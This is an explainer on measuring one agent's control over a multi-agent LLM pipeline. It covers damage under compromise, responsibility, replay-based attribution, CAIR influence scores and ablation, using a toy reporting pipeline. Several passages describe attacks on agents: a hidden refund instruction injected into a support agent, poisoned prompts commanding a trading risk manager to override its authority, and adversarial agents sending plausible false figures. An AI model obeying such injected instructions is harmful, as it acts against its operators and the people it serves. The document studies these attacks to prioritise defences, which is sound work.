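# Measuring how much one agent controls the outcome of a multi-agent pipeline

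## What does it mean for one agent to control a pipeline's outcome?

Measuring one agent's control over a multi-agent pipeline means quantifying how much the final result depends on that agent. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as web search or write access to a database. It receives messages and produces an output. A pipeline is a set of agents that pass outputs to one another to produce one final result. The measurement matters most when an agent goes wrong. If an operator runs ten agents and can closely guard only two, which two to guard depends on what each agent could do to the result if an attacker took it over, or if it began to make the same mistake every time.

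IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government, describes a supply chain case in which a hallucinated inventory figure, a stock level with no record behind it, leads later steps to order too much or too little. If one agent reads the stock, a second forecasts demand and a third places the order, the size of the order depends on the first agent's figure, even though that agent can't buy anything. A list of each agent's permissions would not show this influence.

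*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, requires such a system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. Two agents that run on the same underlying model qualify, but a planner, a critic and a verifier that are all steps inside one participant do not.

### Who can send messages to whom

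The pipeline's topology is the pattern of which agents may send messages to which others. In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a star, one agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which communicate only with the hub. The hub is usually an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and assembles their answers. In a complete network, every agent can message every other. A common hybrid has an orchestrator and direct links between its workers.

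*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents the star, the complete network and the hybrid as sets of one-way links. With five agents, a chain has 4 links, a star has 8, and a complete network and a hybrid each have 20. The hybrid has the same links as the complete network and differs only in the orchestrator's role.

How agents are connected affects how far their errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked their work before combining it. These figures describe whole designs, so they give a builder a reason to add a checkpoint but don't show which agent to worry about, and the orchestrator doing the checking can also fail.

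### A run as a causal model

To say how much depends on an agent, one needs a model of what would happen if it behaved differently. Two papers from October 2026, *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *From Agents to Edges* (2026), use nearly the same one. The agents act in a fixed order. Each sees the task *q* and the messages from the agents linked to it, and its output is a random draw:

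$$a_j \sim \pi_j(\,\cdot \mid q,\ \text{messages received by } j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is agent *j*'s policy, the probability of each possible output given its model, role and instructions. The last agent's output is the final result, and a scoring rule turns it into an outcome score *Y*, such as a number between 0 and 1.

Both papers assume that no message loops back. A pipeline with loops can be described the same way if each turn counts as a separate step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for a single agent, writing its run as a sequence of decisions and tool results with one score at the end. In a looping pipeline, an agent that takes three turns would occupy three steps.

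The model is useful for studying interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a run, after which everything downstream runs again. An intervention can force a particular output, alter what a tool returned, or swap in a different model from that point on. The outputs are random draws, so a single rerun proves little. Shah therefore reruns the remaining steps many times after each change and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

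A small pipeline that publishes reports shows how this works. Retrievers R1 and R2 each look up a figure and send it to a writer, W. W sends a report to a checker, C, and the system publishes whatever C returns. To "lie" means to send false content in place of the honest output, whatever the reason. The rules are these:

- If all four agents are honest, the system always publishes a correct report. It would do so without C as well.
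- If one retriever lies, W follows the lie half the time and otherwise uses the honest figure. C passes the false report, because the text matches a source.
- If W lies, C withholds the report 80% of the time and passes it the other 20%.
- If C lies, the system publishes the lie.

Damage is the worsening of the outcome score when one agent is compromised and the others behave normally. Take "false report published" as the event to count:

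$$D_i = P(\text{false report} \mid i \text{ lies}) - P(\text{false report} \mid \text{all honest})$$

The second term is zero because the honest team never publishes a false report. For R1, the first term is the chance that W follows the lie times the chance that C lets it through, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The first term is also 0.5 for R2, while it is 0.2 for W and 1.0 for C.

Each of these numbers depends on the other agents as well as the one being measured. If W's operator rewrote its instructions so that it held back whenever the two figures disagreed, R1's damage by this measure would fall to zero even if R1 stayed the same. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) finds the same dependence in a simulation of a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. For one failed treatment, the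 paper estimates an 82% chance that a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have saved the patient. It attributes 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have responded afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. An earlier paper on the same method, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), reports that other agents' behaviour often accounts for much of an action's effect.

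### Contribution, influence, responsibility and damage

People who ask which agent "matters most" may have any of four quantities in mind, and the reporting pipeline gives different answers for them.

Contribution is how much an agent adds to the outcome score when it works as intended. C adds nothing when the other three agents are honest, because the correct report would go out anyway. This is consistent with C's damage of 1.0, since contribution and damage measure different things.

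Influence is how much the outcome score depends on what an agent does, under a stated change to that agent. The choice of change matters: rewording an honest figure from R1 presumably has no effect, while replacing it with a false one makes half the reports false. Lu and colleagues therefore treat any measure of influence as the answer to a query with three settings: what change to make to the agent, which combinations of other agents to change along with it, and what to score. If a setting is missing, two people can get different influences for the same agent without either making a mistake.

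A single experiment can yield two measures of an agent's influence. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent is told to sway another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and the baseline is a set of runs without that instruction. The paper separates the effect of giving the instruction from the shift observed when the agent actually tries to sway the other. An operator worried about a hostile instruction getting into an agent's prompt wants the first measure, because it includes the cases where the agent doesn't act on the instruction.

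Responsibility concerns a single run that has already failed. Chockler and Halpern gave the standard definition in *Responsibility and Blame*. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the agent's action alone to decide the outcome. In an election won 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice was decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6 (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*).

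In a run where R1 lied, W followed the lie and C passed the report, all three agents have responsibility 1 under this definition, because each could have prevented the false report alone. The report would have been correct if R1 had been honest or if W had used the other figure, and nothing false would have gone out if C had withheld the text. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) breaks such ties by assigning the failure to the earliest decisive error, defined as an error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here that is R1's lie. This convention is sensible for debugging but a weak basis for deciding what to guard, because W has responsibility 1 in this run while a lying W gets a false report published only one time in five.

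Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is somewhat closer to a forecast, since it averages responsibility over the possibilities an agent could not rule out. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman bears responsibility 1 for the death and the others bear 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The average still depends on what the agents knew when they acted, and doesn't measure what would happen if someone else took over a marksman's rifle.

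A defender needs to know how much damage a compromised agent can do. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally in work on robot swarms and power grids, and the definition also applies to language models. An attacker picks *k* agents and replaces their policies with ones that minimize the team's expected reward. The other agents keep their policies, because a deployed system is assumed not to retrain during an attack. When *k* = 1, the attacker's best choice is the agent whose compromise does the most damage.

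This definition assumes a clever attacker, but many failures don't involve an attacker at all. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes reliable, faulty and adversarial agents. A retriever that reads the wrong column of a table every day is faulty, and its errors may be so odd that W ignores them. An adversarial retriever would choose a false figure that looks right. The 0.5 for R1 therefore applies to the lie described in the rules, and a more persuasive lie could raise it.

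For the same reason, a comparison between agents is fair only if the attacks are comparable. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) attacked different roles in a team of trading agents. Compromising the risk manager, which held the final decision, changed the trade on 98.9% of attackable days when the attacker wanted to buy and 95.5% when the attacker wanted to sell. In the other four scenarios, the rate was between 13.8% and 53.3%. But each role faced a different kind of attack, and the risk manager's included direct access to its prompt and an explicit command to override its authority. The paper seems right not to attribute the high rate to the role itself, and the result is not clear evidence about C's position in the reporting pipeline.

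### The outcome score comes first

All the damage figures so far count false reports, but an operator might care instead about whether readers get a correct report. By that measure, W's damage rises to 1.0, because when W lies, C stops 80% of the false reports but no correct report replaces them. The retrievers' damage stays at 0.5, because W uses the honest figure half the time.

| Compromised agent | Damage: false report published | Damage: no correct report |
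|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Between the two columns, the writer goes from the least dangerous agent to a tie for the most dangerous, although the pipeline is the same. Most operators' judgments would fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a withheld report does a fraction *w* of the harm of a false one. The writer's damage is then 0.2 + 0.8*w*, which exceeds the retrievers' 0.5 once *w* is above 0.375. A missed newsletter issue may well fall below that threshold, but failing to send a flood warning could be nearly as bad as sending a false all-clear, and the writer would then deserve more protection than either retriever.

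Lu and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a medical consultation system. They replaced the language model behind one role at a time and scored the system on diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. The agents' ranking by one score was nearly the reverse of their ranking by the other. Replacing the specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain from any replacement. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both scores. The experiment had no attacker, so it concerns influence rather than damage, but both depend on the score in the same way.

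Security research has not settled on a score either. Its usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but Yang and colleagues found that benchmarks differ in what they count as a success. One may count messages that fooled a single agent, while another may count whole runs that ended in harm, so their rates cannot be compared directly. Yang and colleagues recommend stating which event is counted and in what unit, and reporting ordinary task performance separately, which would keep the table's two columns distinct.

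Even a clearly stated attack success rate may not reflect how much money is lost. A reversed trade on a day when the price barely moves counts as a successful attack but costs almost nothing. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* also started with $100,000 and measured how much the final capital changed when the attacked decision replaced the original one on a single day.

A score computed only from the final output can also miss a lost constraint. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) points to runs in which an agent silently drops a constraint and the answer still looks correct. If R1's source said that a figure was provisional and W left that out, a score that checks only the number would record no damage. Operators who care about such conditions have to include them in the score before measuring.

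### What a good measure should do

Once an operator has fixed the score, they can find the most dangerous agent directly by compromising each one in turn and comparing the results. This takes four experiments for the reporting pipeline. Real systems require much more work, because outputs vary, so each experiment needs many runs, and somebody has to search for the most effective attack against each agent. Finding the most harmful group of agents is far harder still. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 agents out of 1,000, and Li and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

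Researchers therefore use substitutes. They change an agent's output, remove the agent, divide credit among the agents using the Shapley value (a formula from game theory), or estimate the agent's importance from the communication graph. A measure is useful to a defender if it predicts which agent's compromise would do the most harm, without using too many resources. In the reporting pipeline, with false reports as the score, that means ranking C first, the two retrievers tied for second, and W last.

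## What happens to the result when an agent's output is changed?

The most direct way to measure an agent's influence is to change its output and run the rest of the pipeline again. Finding the agents whose messages best match the final answer does not show influence, though it avoids the cost of new runs because most operators already have logs of many finished ones.

Suppose R1 and R2 in the reporting pipeline share a model, a prompt and a source. They always return the same figure, and both agree with the published report in 100% of honest runs. This would be true even if W read only R1's messages, because the shared model, prompt and source make R2's figure match R1's. To find out whether W uses R2's message, somebody has to put a false figure in it and run W and C again. About half the reports will be false if W uses both retrievers, and none will be if it ignores R2.

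Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, encountered the same problem in real data. They used ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for safety testing, to study the routes by which malicious content reaches an agent. Responses from services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the first figure mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02), which is consistent with no difference between routes.

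### Finding the culprit by reading logs

A more careful way to read logs is to examine one failed run at a time and identify the step that caused the failure. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025 with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. It defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts judged this from the logs, without correcting the steps and rerunning the systems. The work took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

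Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave several of them the logs with a simple prompt. On the short logs, which average nine steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52% of the time. On the long ones the best result was 39%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Naming the agent is easier, and Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long logs. More elaborate methods score about as well:

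- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check how each agent used the information it received, and find the right step in 54.0% of short logs and 31.0% of long ones.
- Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace errors backwards from the final failure, and reach 50.0% and 32.8%.
- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, train a classifier on a model's internal activations, and reach 45.4% and 33.3%.

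The best log readers pick the wrong step in almost half of the short logs and about six in ten of the long ones. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) explain that longer logs are harder because the steps that produced a wrong answer are scattered among other agents' work, later agents paraphrase earlier content, and some early errors get corrected. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carries through to the final answer. Someone who only traced the answer to its source would arrive at the program, even though its output was correct.

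Methods for locating the error can probably be improved. Zheng and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model, located the error in 47.6% of short logs, while the model itself managed at most 14.3% when prompted. Accuracy is also much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark made by inserting a known error into successful runs. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% there after training on other runs from the same benchmark. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they can leave traces. Guo and colleagues found that one system's records revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, and removed those records before testing.

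Accuracy on Who&When measures only agreement with the experts' judgment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. The "counterfactual verification" in Liao and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because a model judges whether a repair would have worked without anyone trying it. *VERSE* (2026) reran recorded runs and found that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses no expert labels and instead credits a diagnosis when acting on it improves the rerun. This differs from finding the earliest cause, because a fix can work without addressing that cause. If R1 lies, for example, C can still withhold the report.

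A more basic limitation of logs, for someone deciding what to guard, is that they contain only the failures that have already happened. C never lies in the honest runs of the reporting pipeline, so even the most skilful reading of those runs could not reveal that compromising C does damage of 1.0.

### How big a change?

Rerunning a pipeline with a changed output requires choosing a replacement for what the agent produced. The mildest replacement is a new random sample from the same model, given the same prompt and messages. A larger change is to substitute a plausible but different output, and the largest is to substitute a hostile one written to make the result worse. Removing the agent's output entirely has its own complications, which the next section covers.

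In the reporting pipeline, with false reports as the score, these changes have the following effects:

| Change | R1 | R2 | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the honest output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausible substitute, still true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausible substitute, but false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Hostile substitute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Redrawing does nothing because an honest agent produces another honest output. Hostile substitution is simply the damage experiment from the first section. The plausible substitute has no single value. For R1 it could be this year's stock figure in a different format or last year's figure, and both look reasonable on the page. (The last two rows are equal only because the pipeline's rules treat all false content alike.)

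Any substitute should differ from the original output in only one respect. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, where agents played repeated two-player games and sent each other a message before every move. They isolated the effect of a message's content by comparing the real message with unrelated text in the same format. They then compared the unrelated text with and without the partner's label to isolate the effect of seeming to come from the partner.

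That label can strongly affect whether a model corrects a claim. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that kept the exact wording of a wrong claim but varied its apparent source between the model's own reasoning and a user, a tool or memory. Changing only the source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. A test of R1 should therefore deliver the false figure under R1's name and in R1's usual format. Otherwise, the test may measure how W reacts to an unfamiliar sender.

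### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, a tool released in June 2026, turns these ideas into a procedure. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carries out the decision made one step earlier, though it looks like the cause of the refund.

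To test a step, the tool does the following:

1. It restores the exact state from which the agent made its decision, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far.
2. It makes one of five changes: redraw the decision, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or swap the model from that step onward.
3. It lets the agent decide everything afterwards afresh, and scores the outcome between 0 and 1.
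4. It repeats the rerun *K* times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

Because the later outputs are random draws, one change yields a distribution of outcomes, and any estimate of it needs a margin of error. Shah uses the Wilson interval for the share of bad outcomes. If a share $\hat p$ of the *K* reruns end badly, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K} + \dfrac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{K}}$$

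with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten false reports in 20 reruns of R1's lie give an interval from 30% to 70%. If C lies and all 20 reports are false, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, whereas the usual textbook formula would give it no width at all. For the difference between two conditions, Shah uses a bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the recorded outcomes and notes how much the difference varies from one draw to the next.

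Redrawing has two uses here. In a run that has already failed, it shows whether a fresh decision at that step would probably have avoided the failure. In a test of a substitute, it supplies the noise floor, the amount by which the score moves when only chance has changed. The effect of the substitute is what remains above the floor:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{bad} \mid \text{substitute}) - P(\text{bad} \mid \text{redraw})$$

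The second term is zero in the reporting pipeline but would rarely be zero in practice. If a real retriever's redrawn outputs led to a false report in 4% of runs and its lies did so in 50%, the lies would account for 46 percentage points. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), ReplayRCA takes a similar precaution by pairing each changed action with a placebo run that repeats the original action. *VERSE* guards against luck by counting a repair only if it also works in a second replay.

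Redrawing steps in a failed run has a trap, which the reporting pipeline can illustrate with one extra assumption. Suppose that R1 misreads its source in one run in ten, that the others never introduce errors, and that the agents act in the order R1, R2, W, C. In one run, R1 misreads the source, W uses the wrong figure, and C passes the report. Redrawing each step, along with everything after it, gives these results:

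| Step redrawn | Chance of a false report | Fall from the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| R2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 |

R2 did nothing wrong, and redrawing it produces the same correct figure as before. R2 still appears to have a large effect because the rerun also gives W a second chance to choose the right figure. Shah deals with this by blaming the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is W, the last point at which a new decision could have saved the run. Who&When instead blames the earliest decisive error, which would be R1. Shah's rule makes sense if the aim is to find where a run became unrecoverable, but both rules are weak guides to what to protect.

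The evidence that the tool works is still thin. Shah tested it on artificial runs with a known answer, and in a three-step example it correctly identified the middle step as the one that decided the outcome. A second test covered failures that occur only when two steps go wrong together, for which Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that these two tests are the only validation and that Shah does not report how often a replayed run matches the original.

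Their own experiment shows why that figure matters. They saved 24 states of a test environment with randomly failing tools and continued each one under a fixed set of rules, with no language model involved. The restored copies were identical to the saved states byte for byte, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies would not have exposed the problem, because the five continuations of each state always matched one another. Checking only outcomes would also have missed it, because the final scores happened to be the same throughout. The continuations differed from the original run because the saved states left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

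With language models, an exact match is often impossible. Shah notes that the output of models hosted by a provider varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, although a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. An operator who can't get exact replay should compare the altered runs with restored, unaltered ones, because comparing them with the original log would mix the effect of the change with the effect of an imperfect restoration.

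### CAIR's influence score

Shah's method needs somebody to define a bad outcome. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) is meant to rank agents on any task, so it measures how much the text of the final output changes. The operator supplies representative queries, at least one for each thing the pipeline can do, and CAIR runs each query once without changes. Then, for every activation (each time an agent takes a turn), a language model writes a substitute that is as different as possible from the agent's output while remaining a valid response to its input. The rest of the pipeline runs again from that substitute. Because the substitute must be both different and valid, CAIR falls in the middle of the scale of changes.

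To compare two texts, CAIR turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and takes the cosine distance between them. This distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It gives the final output change (FOC) and the agent output change (AOC):

$$FOC = 1 - \cos(\text{final output},\ \text{new final output})$$

$$AOC = 1 - \cos(\text{agent's output},\ \text{substitute})$$

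A drastic substitute will tend to change the final output more than a mild one, and CAIR tries to correct for this:

$$OC = FOC - AF \times AOC$$

The amplification factor *AF* is the share of activations still to come, counting the current one. For the second of four activations, it is 3/4. CAIR also records the workflow change (WC), an edit distance that counts how many activations were added, removed or replaced compared with the original sequence. In a system with an orchestrator, for instance, a strange answer may lead the orchestrator to call a different agent next. The influence score combines the two:

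$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times OC + 0.4 \times WC$$

The weights are adjustable, and Giloni and colleagues advise giving workflow change a higher weight when agents have more freedom to decide who acts next. In the current formula, one extra activation adds 0.4, more than most changes in wording could add. An agent that acts several times receives the highest of its scores.

For example, suppose the substitute is 0.40 away from R2's honest output, W follows the substitute, and the published report ends up 0.36 away from the original. R2 acts second of four, so *AF* is 0.75 and OC is 0.36 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.06. The order of the agents is fixed, so WC is 0, and R2's score is 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036.

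R1 does the same job as R2, receives the same damage and produces the same distances, but its score differs because it acts first. Its *AF* is 1, so its OC is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04 and its score is −0.024. If the two retrievers swapped places in the running order, they would swap scores. In general, when a change of size *d* passes through to the final output in full, OC equals *d*(1 − *AF*), which is zero for the first of four agents and 0.75*d* for the last. The formula therefore favors late agents whether or not they have more influence, though in many pipelines they may well have more.

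A different problem is that the writer, W, can score higher when C catches its false report than when C lets it through. Suppose W's substitute is also 0.40 away from its honest report. If C passes it unchanged, FOC is 0.40, and with an *AF* of 0.5 the score is 0.12. If C withholds it, the system returns a notice that there is no report today. That notice might be 0.90 away from the original, which would raise W's score to 0.42. The score rises because CAIR measures change of any kind, and a safe refusal is a large change. W's score also depends on what C does in that rerun. Averaging over many reruns would give a stable score, but it would still count the refusals as influence.

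The formula also has no noise floor. FOC would be above zero even if W only reworded its honest report, and subtracting *AF* × AOC corrects for the size of the substitution, not for ordinary variation between runs. An operator could add a floor by resampling each agent's output a few times and scoring the new outputs the same way.

CAIR's cost grows with the square of the number of activations, *J*. Changing the first output means running *J* − 1 later activations again, changing the second means *J* − 2, and so on, for a total of *J*(*J* − 1)/2. Writing the substitutes takes another *J* model calls, which brings the total to

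$$\frac{J(J-1)}{2} + J = \frac{J(J+1)}{2}$$

For the four activations of the reporting pipeline, this count is 10. The longest case Giloni and colleagues observed had 13 activations, so the count is 91, plus 13 for the original run, and the analysis took 1,466 seconds. They estimate that 15 queries with 70 activations each would take about a week. These figures assume one rerun per change. With 20 reruns per change, the 78 repeated activations in the 13-activation case would become 1,560.

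Operators do this work in advance. When a new query arrives, CAIR looks up the most similar representative query and uses its stored ranking, which takes almost no time. Giloni and colleagues use the ranking to decide which agents should get extra safety checks. A later section compares CAIR with other measures.

### When text distance misleads

The distance between two embeddings is a weak guide to whether a change matters. "We have 1,200 units in stock" and "We have 7,200 units in stock" differ by one digit, so their embeddings are likely to be close, although the second could cause a costly mistake. A complete rewrite of the first sentence might be much further away and change nothing. Giloni and colleagues were satisfied with the distances their embedding model produced, but they checked it on only five pairs of structured records.

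Jin and colleagues studied a different question, but their results are less encouraging. They tested whether standard representations of an agent's steps, including text embeddings, separate the step that caused a failure from the other steps. On a separation scale from −1 to 1, the best representation reached 0.17 on the long Who&When logs and 0.03 on the short ones. These low scores suggest that an error that ruins a run can look much like the correct steps around it. For a pipeline with a clear task, scoring the outcome directly is safer, for instance by checking whether the published figure is right. Shah also prefers rule-based outcomes, because using a language model as a judge adds noise.

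CAIR's results also depend on which model writes the substitutes and how it interprets its instructions. One of CAIR's prompts calls for a significantly different but plausible-sounding output. For R1, a model could write a wrong figure or an accurate answer about a different warehouse, and W might use the wrong figure but discard the answer about the other warehouse. Running several substitutes for each agent and reporting the spread of results would show how much a ranking depends on the substitute used.

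### Rerunning everything after the change

In a pipeline with several rounds, researchers have to follow a change through all the later rounds. Lorè and colleagues did this in only some of their experiments. Across their games, exchanging messages cut the rate at which agents switched moves between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. To find out why, they first replayed recorded games, changing a message but not the history. This isolates the message's immediate effect on the next choice. But in a live game, a different choice would have changed the partner's next message and move, so in another experiment they altered the agents' internal activations and let the whole game play out again.

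Suppose C could send reports back to W with comments. A lie from R1 would affect the first draft, then C's comments on it, then the second draft. If a tester changed R1's figure but kept C's recorded comments, those comments would be about the original draft, and the test would miss any correction C might have prompted after reading the changed one.

Agents also affect one another through files and databases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier fixes. A rerun that restores the messages but not the files would leave out this part of an agent's influence or attribute it to the wrong agent.

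Some actions can't be undone. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but name hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as its main limits. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. If an agent pays invoices or sends emails, the operator will have to simulate those actions too, and the measured influence will be only as realistic as the simulation.

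## What does removing an agent show, and what does it hide?

Instead of changing what an agent sends, a tester can take the agent out and see how the others manage without it. This is an ablation. Comparing the result with that of the full team gives the agent's leave-one-out score:

$$\text{LOO}_i = E[Y \mid \text{all agents present}] - E[Y \mid i \text{ removed, others unchanged}]$$

Here *E*[*Y*] is the average outcome score over many runs, and a positive result means that the team does worse without the agent. (Lu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the signs of their results are reversed here.)

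Removing an agent from the reporting pipeline requires rules for how the system runs without it. If one retriever is missing, W uses the other's figure. If both are missing, or if W is missing, there is no report. If C is missing, the system publishes W's report unchecked. Suppose a run scores 1 when a correct report goes out and 0 otherwise. The full team scores 1. It still scores 1 if only one of R1, R2 or C is removed, but it scores 0 if W is removed. The leave-one-out score is therefore 1 for W and 0 for the other three.

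C ties for last place even though it can do damage of 1.0. Counting false reports instead would not help, because the remaining honest agents never publish any, so all four agents would score zero.

Leave-one-out scores can also be negative. On WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, Lu and colleagues removed the agent that looked least useful, then tested the smaller team on new tasks. Its success rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the full team's, and it used 26.5% fewer tokens.

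### Ways to remove an agent

A tester can delete an agent and send its incoming messages straight to the next one, keep the agent in place but make its message empty, or take away its tools. In the reporting pipeline, where only the retrievers have tools, these choices give different leave-one-out scores:

| What the tester does | R1 | R2 | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the agent and reroutes its messages | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
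| Makes its message empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts its tools, and it admits finding nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts its tools, and it guesses a wrong figure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

C's score rises from 0 to 1 in the second row because the system publishes whatever C returns, so no report comes out when C returns an empty message. Deleting C shows whether the honest team needs a checker. For an operator planning for outages, silencing C is the more useful test because it shows what would happen if the checker's server went down.

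Removing an agent may also remove a permission that no other agent has. In a programming team that Lu and colleagues tested, a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer worked on one program, and only the coder could edit it. Every team without the coder scored zero, but this doesn't show whether the team needed the coder's skill or only its write access. Replacing the coder's model while leaving its tools in place also lowered success under every topology, so skill mattered too.

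Testers can also remove a single message. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) studies an integrator, an agent that combines the answers and reasoning of several others. The paper reruns the integrator with and without each message and compares the difference with the variation between runs on identical inputs. Some messages with wrong answers made the integrator more likely to succeed, and others made it less likely. A solver can make an arithmetic mistake and still supply the right equation, so checking whether each agent's answer is correct would not show what that agent contributed.

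### When the system cannot run

Many pipelines can't run without their orchestrator or final agent, so evaluators have to choose a score for the missing run. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns zero. Its stock-trading team has three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into bullish, bearish and neutral outlooks, and a trader that makes the decision. The paper measures each agent's contribution by comparing coalitions, which are subsets of agents treated as present. The seven agents form 128 coalitions, but any coalition without the trader, without an analyst, or without a path from an analyst to the trader automatically scores zero, so only 49 need to be run.

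This saves a lot of computing, but when the score without an agent is zero, the agent's leave-one-out score equals the whole team's score, however well or badly the agent does its own job. Xia and colleagues score their teams by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a risk-free rate by its volatility and can be negative. In early 2025 the team with fixed prompts had a ratio of −2.78 on Nvidia shares. Leave-one-out would give the trader −2.78 too, even if the analysts had given it wrong information.

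Lu and colleagues warn that scoring these runs as zero mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. In their results, the systems needed an orchestrator but did about equally well with either model in that role. Removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 0.16 to 0.34, more than removing any other agent in the same system, while giving it a different model changed the rate by between −0.04 and +0.03. These figures average over many combinations of altered agents, a method the next section explains.

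Removing the orchestrator's functions one at a time would be more informative than removing them all at once. In these systems, the software substitutes a generic plan if it can't read the orchestrator's. A tester could therefore disable the orchestrator during planning but still let it assemble the final answer, which would show how much its planning contributes. Asking a model to imagine the removal also avoids a crash, but a later section shows that this method is unreliable.

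### The backup problem

R1 and R2 each score zero because either one can supply the figures without the other. An operator who removed every agent with a score of zero would remove both, leaving W with no figures to write about. The same thing happened on WorkBench, where two agents had the same role and the same tools for customer records and email. Lu and colleagues report that the second added nothing once the first was present, and that leave-one-out gave most of the team scores near zero.

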